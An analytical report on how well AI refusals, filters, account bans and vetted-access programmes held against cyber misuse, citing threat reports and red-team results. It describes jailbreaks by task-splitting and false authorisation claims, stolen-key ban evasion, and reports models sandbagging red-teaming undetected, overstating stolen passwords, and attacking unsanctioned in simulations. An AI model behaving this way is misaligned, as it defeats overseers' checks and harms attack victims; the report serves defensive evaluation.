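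Anthropic had trained Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour, and the attackers had to persuade it to take part. They claimed to work for legitimate security companies, and their software gave Claude small tasks that each looked acceptable on its own. Anthropic reports no refusal that stopped any stage of the operation.

Claude mapped the targets' networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

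These estimates come from Anthropic's analysis of its own records, which outsiders can't check. They also measure Claude's share of the work, which is not the same as the share of the harm it made possible. The group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source hacking tools, and a well-resourced state team could presumably have attacked some of the same targets without AI, though more slowly. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to spend time checking its results.

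Monitoring caught an attack that the model's refusals had not stopped. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 because it went on for so long, and banned accounts over the next ten days as it identified them. Anthropic does not give the date of the group's first request, so the delay before detection is unknown. But some of the campaigns had run over several days, and the attackers had already broken into some of their targets and taken data.

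The bans could not reverse this. In one intrusion, Claude had created a hidden user account in the victim's database, which would keep working after the attackers lost access to Claude. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had handed its continuing access to victims' systems to other teams. Notifying the victims was therefore as important as banning the accounts. Anthropic later improved its cyber classifiers and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

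### Partial refusals at OpenAI

OpenAI's reports contain clearer examples of refusals that hindered an attacker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) stated that the company had found no evidence that its models gave attackers new offensive abilities. In one case, also described in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), accounts apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminals sought help with malware that steals passwords and controls victims' machines remotely.

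The models refused clearly malicious requests with no legitimate use, IT Brew (2025) reports. The criminals then asked for coding help one step at a time, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The refusals forced them to assemble more of the code themselves, and OpenAI eventually banned the accounts.

Refusal had similar limits in a February 2026 propaganda case. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's investigation of the account revealed much more of the operation than the one plan ChatGPT had refused to help with, and from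 this evidence OpenAI inferred a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

### What account bans caught in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on bans. It analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators had found them. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) notes that 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. So these people had often received substantial help before they lost their accounts.

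Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of the cyber cases show how much attackers could do first:

| Attackers | What they used Claude for | What they had already done |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-linked espionage group | Running phishing campaigns, working inside victims' networks, rebuilding malware that security products had detected | Stole mail from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 national identity records |
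| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Finding exposed passwords and keys, exploring victims' systems, extracting data | Took over a terabyte of data from one company and reached about 200 customers of another |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two university students | Searching security products for flaws and writing exploits, often unattended | Found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month and broke into a retailer and an education company |
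| One French-speaking hacktivist | Developing an exploit, directing several AI agents, building a search engine for stolen personal data | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and published a database for looking up members of a political movement |

None of these reports describes a refusal that ended the operation. Anthropic did record a refusal in a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, when Claude was asked to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. The operator got around the refusal by attributing the claims to anonymous sources.

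The attackers' speed explains much of the damage. In one of the suspected ShinyHunters intrusions, they went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they ran Claude for roughly three weeks on a stolen API key, a code that lets software use a customer's account. A ban after three weeks would be too late to stop a three-hour break-in, although it could still prevent later ones.

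Bans work better when the harm takes time to develop. In the same report, Anthropic describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. Most of the articles attracted few real readers, and Anthropic removed the account before the network had built an audience. A data thief can do harm without an audience, so the developer has much less time to react.

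Stolen keys weaken bans further. The hacktivist ran his campaign for a month entirely on keys he found exposed in public software packages, and switched between them so that his traffic blended in with the owners'. Another criminal stole keys from an AI company and immediately moved his attacks onto them. Each stolen key counts as another account in the ban calculation, and the attacker doesn't have to open it. The owner pays for the usage, and the activity initially appears to be the owner's.

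Some of these attackers may have faced only trained refusals and after-the-fact monitoring, so their cases do not necessarily show that the newest filters failed. Anthropic says the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but does not list the versions. Opus 4.6 had no filters that blocked cyber requests. Opus 4.7 did, but it came out in April 2026, about four months into the period.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos and credits this partly to their safeguards, but Fable was publicly available for only about two months of the period. Fable's filters send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so someone who tried to misuse Fable could appear in the records as an Opus user.

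### Misuse that a developer cannot see

Threat reports cover only misuse that was detected, and they probably also leave out attackers who were blocked by a filter on the first day and gave up. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical. The reports are strong evidence that refusals sometimes fail and that bans sometimes come late, but they can't show how often either happens.

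Each company also sees only what happens on its own systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different AI models at different points in an operation. One developer might see only debugging requests and another only translation requests, so neither would have enough evidence to recognise the attack.

According to TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage*, the Chinese group APT31 posed as a security researcher and used Gemini, Google's model, to automate vulnerability analysis and plan tests against targets. Google identified and disabled the accounts.

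In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale, and Google thinks that finding it may have stopped them. Google protects Gemini with classifiers, trained safeguards and account bans, but it doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini, according to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, citing *Fortune*. If so, none of those measures could have caught them, and the defence depended on finding the exploit before the criminals used it.

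## Do refusals and filters hold against skilled testers?

Threat reports cover only the attackers a developer noticed. Red-teamers record every attempt, including failures, so their tests can show how much work it takes to get past a model's safeguards when the tester isn't banned for trying.

### What the testers measure

Safeguard testers look mainly for universal jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI asked its private testers to show that a single attack could get prohibited answers on several examples, and it judged those answers against written criteria. It then tried the promising attacks on the longer CyberGym and ExploitBench tests, because its highest priority was to block attacks that let the model work as an agent over many steps.

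The longer tests also show how much skill the model keeps after a jailbreak. An attack that gets past the safeguards may confuse the model, so that it agrees to write an exploit but writes a bad one. Testers can check for this by dividing the model's score while jailbroken by its normal score. With the filters' blocking switched off, this ratio was over 99% for the best attack that OpenAI's automated search found against GPT-5.6 Sol.

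Testers also record how long an attack took to develop, usually in hours of expert work. This matters because few people expect any model to be free of universal jailbreaks. OpenAI thinks some will probably exist for any model, and aims to make finding one take an attacker considerable time and effort. But the time an attack takes also depends on the tester's experience. OpenAI deliberately rehires firms that have attacked its earlier models, and their staff start with techniques and knowledge that a newcomer would need time to acquire.

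### Six hours for GPT-5.5, and every round for GPT-5.6

AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak drew prohibited content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

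GPT-5.5, the model behind those safeguards, was a capable attacker. In AISI's tests, it was the second model to complete a 32-step simulated intrusion into a company network, succeeding in two of ten attempts.

GPT-5.6 had stronger safeguards, including the classifiers that read the model's activations. AISI tested them in several rounds before launch, and OpenAI improved the system after each round. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, some of which supported long agentic work on finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The testers often needed only hours to find a jailbreak, and the jailbroken model appeared to keep its skill on public tests of offensive security.

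OpenAI is unlikely to have exaggerated these results, because it published them in the safety report for a product it was about to sell. They count against both the alignment view and filters, because refusals and filters together did not stop a team with AISI's skill and access.

By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each attack that AISI reported. AISI still expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

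### What the testers could see

AISI had grey-box access, meaning a partial view of the system's internals. It could see the checking model's reasoning, the classifiers' verdicts and the exact wording of the policy. A real attacker sees only an answer, a refusal or an interruption, and has to guess the cause.

A tester who can see which checks failed may need far fewer attempts than an attacker who can't. Suppose an attack has to get past three checks, and there are ten ideas to try for each. The tester can work on each check separately and needs at most 30 attempts. An attacker who learns only that the whole attempt failed may have to try all 1,000 combinations. The real advantage could be much smaller, since one idea may defeat several checks at once. OpenAI could measure it by letting one team see which checks failed and giving an equally skilled team an ordinary account.

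Testers may also face no risk of being banned. The best evidence on this comes from biology, where OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 over several months. OpenAI switched off account enforcement for the testers, showed them the monitor's reasoning, and gave them versions of the model with some guardrails removed. The testers wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

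AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger over that period. Towards the end, developing a universal attack on the whole system required sophisticated techniques and set off many flags. An ordinary user who raised that many flags would probably have lost their account before finishing.

So a jailbreak takes accounts as well as hours. Suppose an attacker without the privileged view needs 30 hours instead of six, raises 20 flags an hour, and loses an account after every ten flags. He will go through 60 accounts. That would stop most amateurs, though probably not a criminal with a supply of stolen API keys.

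This argument may not fully carry over to cybersecurity. Few people have an innocent reason to send hundreds of requests that trip a biological weapons filter, but a penetration tester might trip a cyber filter all day. A developer that doesn't want to ban its security customers has to tolerate more flags per account, which also gives attackers more attempts.

Attackers also have some advantages over the testers. They can work for months, and they don't need a universal jailbreak if a few answers will do. In the misuse cases, many claimed to have permission or split the job into harmless-looking parts. Expert hours therefore measure how hard it is to get reliable help with plainly prohibited work, and more limited help may be much easier to get.

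### What 700,000 GPU hours found

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also ran an automated search for jailbreaks. It used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 GPU, or about 80 years.

The best attack from the automated search helped OpenAI strengthen the safeguards, but AISI's testers were finding universal jailbreaks in hours during the same pre-launch period. The results don't share a common score, so we can't say exactly how much better the human attacks were. Still, even a search that large evidently missed whole kinds of attack that skilled people could find quickly. An automated search explores the strategies its designers and attacker models can come up with, and more computing power may mostly produce variations on those.

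Automated search for jailbreaks also depends on the attacking model performing at its full ability. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Astra underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. If a model searching for jailbreaks did the same, a failed search would look like evidence of a strong safeguard.

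### Does fixing known attacks make a system robust?

Even after a developer blocks every reported jailbreak, testers have to attack the system again in new ways to learn whether it has become harder to break in general. AISI did this with GPT-5.6 and found more universal jailbreaks after each round of fixes. The fixes may well have slowed the search, but OpenAI doesn't report how long it took in each round.

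Ecologists have a method that could help here. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With two teams of testers, the corresponding estimate is

total number of jailbreaks ≈ (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both

If two teams each find ten jailbreaks and five are the same, there are probably about 20, and the teams have found 15 of them. If only one is the same, the estimate is 100, and fixing all 19 known jailbreaks leaves most of them unfixed. The true total is probably higher, because the formula assumes that all jailbreaks are equally easy to find, and in practice both teams tend to find the easy ones. Four private firms and AISI all tested GPT-5.6, so OpenAI may already have the data to make a rough estimate.

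Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 is limited in a different way, because the new classifier also interrupts ordinary programming more often. An AI developer can always make the next attack harder by refusing more requests, so a fix is only impressive if it still lets harmless ones through.

### Is GPT-6 Astra harder to break?

OpenAI's strongest claim is in *Path to Astra*, which reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who picked prompts at random from such a set would need about 12 attempts on average to get past Astra's refusals, compared with two or three for Sol.

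The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes fixed sets of adversarial prompts that attacker models wrote specifically to beat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that those earlier models are therefore expected to score lower. If the 59% comes from these sets, as seems likely, part of the gap exists because the prompts targeted the earlier models.

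As a precaution, OpenAI took half the prompts in each set from an attacker model it had not used to produce Astra's training data, so Astra could not have done well on them just by memorising one attacker's style. In a separate test, attackers adapted over several turns, and a model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. Those attackers also differed from the ones used in training, and Astra did better than earlier models. This is much better evidence of general robustness than a list of fixed bugs, but it reflects only the model's refusals, because OpenAI left out the production filters.

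The tests of the complete system gave a more mixed result. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer led to successful exploits on ExploitBench, and neither did systematic variations on them. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got the system to help with exploit development. It added mitigations and kept testing them. The earlier fixes therefore seem to have blocked known attacks and close variations on them, but not attacks of a different kind.

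Four private firms also attacked Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. This is a clear improvement on AISI's experience with GPT-5.6, but the two tests differed in several ways:

- OpenAI's description mentions feedback on which stage blocked an attempt. It doesn't mention the checking model's reasoning, which the testers of GPT-5.6 could read.
- The criteria seem stricter. To qualify, an attack had to open up more prohibited behaviour and then leave the model able to produce exploits on ExploitBench. For GPT-5.6, prohibited answers on several examples were enough to pass the first screening.
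- The testers were different. The card's section on jailbreak testing lists no round by AISI, the team that had broken GPT-5.6 every time.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra before release with the cyber classifiers switched off, to see what the model would attempt by itself (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI's later test on a simulated company network also left out the public guardrails, so neither test can show whether those guardrails would have held against skilled testers.

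The card also reports 200,000 GPU hours of automated search, down from 700,000 for GPT-5.6. The drop doesn't mean OpenAI searched less, because the new figure covers one part of the work and counts only the computing used by the model under attack. OpenAI also says its attackers have become more efficient.

Outside evaluators did find improvement in related areas. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, sent Astra and Sol a mix of harmless requests and requests they should refuse. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Youden's J, the measure used in *RefusalBench*, rises from 0.65 to 0.78, so Astra is both stricter and better at telling the two groups apart. Gray Swan, a company that builds attacks on AI agents, tested 1,810 prompt injections, instructions hidden in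 material an agent reads. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Neither evaluation measured how long an expert would need to find a universal cyber jailbreak.

GPT-6 Cyber is meant to do offensive work for vetted customers, so tests need to check whether it stops when a request goes beyond what those customers are allowed to do. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI tested protections with Dragos, an industrial security company, in a controlled lab, using models set to permit more cyber work. The requests progressed from mapping a network to taking sensitive data and operating devices without authorisation. Dragos's published comment praises what a model achieved on a mock power plant, including two zero-days, but this is evidence of the model's skill, not of how well the protections worked.

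### Robustness can be lost again

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. OpenAI responded by making them refuse more high-risk requests and acknowledged that this made them less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

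SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such failure in biology in more detail. SecureBio received several versions of the same model with different safeguards. With the system-level classifiers off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had behaved better with the classifiers off. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions a week later. An updated version refused every request on the test.

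Versions with the full production safeguards refused the task throughout. The filters compensated for a model whose refusals had largely failed, which is what OpenAI says layered safeguards are for. But a test of the whole product can mislead a developer, since SecureBio would have missed the model's failure if it had tested only the production version.

The repair took about a week, but perfect performance on the test that revealed the problem is weak evidence about other requests. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, and a model that is more careful when it suspects one could refuse more in the laboratory than it does for real users. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. Test awareness affects measured refusal rates much more than it affects a successful jailbreak, which works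 whether or not the model has noticed the test.

### Has the expert effort gone up?

The most encouraging figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which found that, for certain categories of malicious request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed 40-fold.

A 40-fold increase could raise the time needed from ten minutes to under seven hours, or from one hour to a full working week. Either would be real progress, but only the second would seriously delay a professional. The comparison covers two models and selected kinds of request, so it shows that safeguards can improve quickly, but not that they do so every six months. AISI also found that vulnerabilities remained.

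The effort needed for a cyber jailbreak seems to have risen less. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak took six hours, and those for GPT-5.6 often took "hours". A 40-fold rise would have meant about 240 hours, or six working weeks, for each new attack. A smaller increase is possible, since "hours" could mean three or 30. Astra may have been much harder to jailbreak, and AISI could check this most directly by reporting how many expert hours it took under the same access conditions as before.

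### Whom these safeguards keep out

Safeguards that experts can break in hours can still be useful against less skilled attackers. AISI's testers are among the world's most experienced at this work, they had privileged access, and OpenAI wanted them to succeed. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6 includes many moderately skilled individuals, who may never find a universal jailbreak or may lose their accounts while looking for one.

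Not every attacker has to find a jailbreak himself. If one expert spends 30 hours finding one and sells it to 100 customers, that is 18 minutes of expert time per customer, and the customers need no special skill at getting past safeguards. Wide use also makes discovery more likely, because the developer sees the same attack coming from many accounts. The harm then depends on how quickly the developer notices and blocks it. OpenAI has a rapid-response team for this, and knowing its response time in real cases would be more useful to defenders than another estimate of expert hours.

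A state intelligence service can easily spare a few days of expert work. It can keep its jailbreak private, use it sparingly, and develop another when that one stops working. Refusals and filters probably slow such a service down a little and create some risk that it will be exposed, but AISI's results give no reason to expect them to keep it out.

In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's point that even a fully jailbroken model doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Besides dealing with the model's safeguards and monitoring, an attacker would need to get into the network and avoid or outpace its defenders. AISI's simulation had no defenders, and a setup error started the models further inside the network than intended. Mathur doubts that these barriers would currently stop an attack. He may be right about poorly defended companies,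 whose risk depends largely on how many people can get access to a model that will carry out an attack.

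## How does restricted access work, and does it hold?

Developers can check customers before giving them access, which limits how many people get a model that will carry out an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this. At first, Anthropic withheld a whole model from the public, while OpenAI withheld the versions that refuse less.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits for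 the work.

Anthropic eventually wanted to release models of this class widely, but first it needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model, and did so later that month with Opus 4.7.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect over 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

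An invitation list can't grow very far. Anthropic itself expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. On 6 October, it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet models, into three tiers that also include Mythos. Glasswing members moved to the highest tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes them as follows:

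| Tier | Work it opens up | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 |

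All three tiers include the Mythos models, but they differ in how much the filters block. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant has to describe their security work, and Anthropic generally keeps their data to look for misuse.

Red Team Access requires evidence that attacking systems is the applicant's real job. A testing firm can show an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. An in-house team must show that its company has a real security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The organisation must also attest that it runs background checks, controls the devices its testers use and limits their outbound network connections. For Specialized Access,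 Anthropic reviews each new applicant together with the US government, and the applicant must explain what it can't do in the tier below.

Even Specialized Access doesn't permit extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or any request with a stated malicious purpose.

In April, Anthropic gave independent researchers access to Mythos only if they belonged to a chosen organisation. By December, they could apply with a passport, and Anthropic aimed to decide within two days. The restriction now applies mainly to the filter settings, and much less to the model itself.

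### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber. On 30 April 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to the practitioner newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch headline pointing out that OpenAI had earlier "dissed" Anthropic for limiting Mythos. In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. By the end of November, OpenAI listed these levels:

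| Level | What it unlocks | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | General models with ordinary safeguards | Anyone with access to the model |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Approved individuals, organisations and governments |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on general models including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved businesses |
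| GPT-6 Cyber | The specialised version of Astra | Red customers with a separate approval |

Blue does little for a defender who wants to use OpenAI's best models. Astra and both GPT-6.2 models keep their ordinary safeguards under Blue, although a Blue user inside an organisation approved for Red can get fewer refusals from Astra. Individuals can't apply for Red.

An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, a small device that proves the user's identity at sign-in, and gave existing individual users until 1 October to get one. Organisations describe their security work and how they intend to use the models. In August, OpenAI listed legal attestations, restrictions on approved uses and monitoring among its controls. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI would closely monitor and supervise organisations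 in Red.

The safeguards stay on by default even after a customer is approved. An administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and on newer models it also has to be on for the individual request. This keeps an organisation's public chatbot, for example, from inheriting its security team's permissions.

OpenAI added checks beyond vetting when it released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, even for its most carefully chosen customers. Only selected Red customers could use the model at first, and by default they had to send their requests from approved network addresses, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI also monitors whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation, and still limits requests that could severely harm essential services. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak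 Red customers* adds that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

### One exploit request at three levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example from May, before the Daybreak tiers existed. A user asks for a working exploit, with instructions, for a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. React's maker had already announced the flaw, so a security team and a criminal might both send a very similar request.

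A user with an ordinary account gets either a notice that the chat was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk or a refusal from GPT-5.5 itself. The refusal comes with an offer of safer help, such as a program that checks whether the user's version of the software is affected. A vetted user of the same model gets the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, and written instructions.

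The user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 declines, even for the vetted user, and offers to help check systems the user's organisation owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the specialised version for more carefully chosen customers, writes a program to attack the site and tests it successfully on the practice server.

The second prompt names a website but contains no evidence that its owner agreed to a test, so GPT-5.5-Cyber has no better information about permission than GPT-5.5 does. OpenAI lets it answer because OpenAI has already checked the customer and will monitor use later. Under restricted access, the developer normally assesses the customer because it accepts that the model can't judge the request.

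The access levels also depend on trained refusals. GPT-5.5's refusal to attack a live site separates the middle level from the top one. OpenAI found a similar separation in August, when GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of advanced requests.

### What vetting adds to a request

When attackers and defenders send the same words, the request doesn't change the odds that the sender is an attacker. A vetting process can:

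odds(attacker | approved) = odds(attacker) × P(approved | attacker) / P(approved | defender)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one applicant in 1,000 is an attacker, and that the developer approves 90% of defenders but only 5% of attackers. An attacker is then 1/18 as likely as a defender to be approved, so about one approved customer in 18,000 is an attacker. No analysis of the requests could reduce the share of attackers if both groups phrase their requests in the same way.

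But attackers have a strong incentive to apply. If one applicant in 50 is an attacker, about one in 880 customers approved by the same process will be an attacker. Attackers would then be slightly more common among vetted users than in the first group before any vetting, and they would have a model that refuses less. Developers therefore need to know how many attackers apply as well as how many they reject, and it is hard to count attackers they fail to recognise.

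The best evidence for vetting is easy for a real security team to provide but hard to fake. A recent test report or a certification meets this standard much better than a description of the applicant's work, which anyone can write. Anthropic asks for links to public registries and certification directories and usually doesn't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot as sufficient proof.

Vetting also creates accountability. If an approved customer attacks a hospital, the developer knows whom to investigate, which organisation to contact and what the customer promised. It knows much less about an anonymous user who gets past a refusal. The prospect of prosecution probably deters an employee of a penetration testing firm, but may not deter a foreign intelligence officer who works through a front company. Anthropic seems to recognise this, since an October version of its *Cyber Verification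 Program* lists, among the reasons for rejecting an organisation, the risk that capabilities could be diverted or that someone could compel the organisation to share its access. Under that version, Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Even reliable identity checks don't show which systems a customer is allowed to attack. OpenAI's policy forbids work that exceeds the customer's authorisation, and Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that they get permission for each test. Both developers still depend heavily on what the customer tells them. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber almost always stayed within the permitted systems, but a dishonest customer can give it a false list of those systems.

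### What withholding a model reveals

The decision to withhold Mythos Preview is good evidence that Anthropic didn't trust refusals to prevent its misuse. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model, not a special version that refuses less. If Anthropic had believed that its training would prevent misuse, it could have sold access to everyone. Instead, it waited for safeguards that work as filters, detecting and blocking dangerous outputs.

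On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release, and that to its knowledge no other company had either. One week later, it released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The release is consistent with Anthropic's earlier explanation that the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, because Fable's deliberately broad filters gave up some precision.

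OpenAI's restrictions on its Cyber models are weaker evidence of how much it trusts refusals, because it trained those models to refuse less. It could fully trust the refusals of its ordinary models and still restrict the Cyber models. Its treatment of Astra is better evidence, because it lets the public use Astra with ordinary safeguards but generally requires Red approval before it relaxes them. OpenAI evidently trusts those safeguards enough for a public release, but doesn't trust the lighter checks for Blue to replace them.

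Developers also have a financial reason to restrict access, because large models are expensive to run and a small group of customers uses less computing power. Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in free usage of Mythos Preview, and planned to charge them $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes once those credits ran out. Cost alone is a poor explanation for the restriction, because Anthropic could have limited demand by charging more and didn't need to give any usage away.

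Liability may matter more. A developer could face lawsuits and regulation if its public model helped cause a major attack, whereas vetted customers have accepted terms that make them partly responsible. A named company officer has to sign off before an approved organisation can use Anthropic's less restricted models in services for its own clients.

Restricting access can also be good publicity, since calling a model too dangerous to release tells customers how capable it is. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a way for the companies to control their most capable cyber models and still make money from them. Companies can have these motives and still worry about misuse, so a decision to withhold a model should count as evidence of that worry but not as a measure of the danger.

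### The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing's restrictions failed on the first day. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private Discord channel had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The group relied partly on the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor. It then guessed the model's online location from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices. Hackers had obtained that information from Mercor, an AI training startup, and it later leaked, according to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg.

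Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a third-party vendor's environment. According to The Next Web, it had found no evidence that the activity affected its core systems or extended beyond that environment. There is good evidence that outsiders used the model, but the details of how they got in come mainly from Bloomberg.

A person familiar with the matter said the group did not use Mythos for cyberattacks, but someone connected with the group would have an obvious reason to say that. No one has publicly tied an attack to the group's access.

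The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, two weeks after getting in, which suggests that Anthropic's monitoring hadn't caught them. If the group really did use the model only for harmless tasks, monitoring for cyber misuse would have found little. Anthropic would have needed to detect unauthorized users regardless of what they asked the model to do.

The incident counts against the access view, because a contractor's access and a good guess were enough to defeat the restriction on Anthropic's most closely guarded model. Still, this failure is known to have given the model to only one small group, whereas a public release would have given it to every criminal with an account. The limits also kept out an important defender while these few curious outsiders got in. Tech Brew (2026) contrasts the group with CISA, the US government's own cybersecurity agency, which Axios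 reported had not received Mythos.

### Stolen credentials and dishonest insiders

A thief who steals an approved customer's credentials can skip the vetting. Ordinary passwords and login codes are easy to steal with a fake sign-in page, because the victim types them in and the thief uses them on the real page. A hardware key prevents this by signing a challenge tied to the website's address, so a signature made for a fake site doesn't work on the real one. Both companies call this phishing-resistant sign-in.

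Hardware keys protect people when they sign in, but software usually connects with an API key. Anthropic's verification programme makes these keys expire after seven days, so a key stolen at a random moment would work for another three and a half days on average. That limit would have cut short a suspected ShinyHunters intrusion that ran for three weeks on a stolen key, but it would not have stopped another that took three hours.

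Anthropic therefore set 15 December 2026 as the date when Defense Access would stop allowing long-lived API keys. It recommends temporary credentials, which software receives after proving where it is running. OpenAI deals with the same weakness by accepting requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses, so a stolen key doesn't work from the thief's own computer. The thief can get around this by sending requests from inside the customer's network, but he first has to break into a security team's systems.

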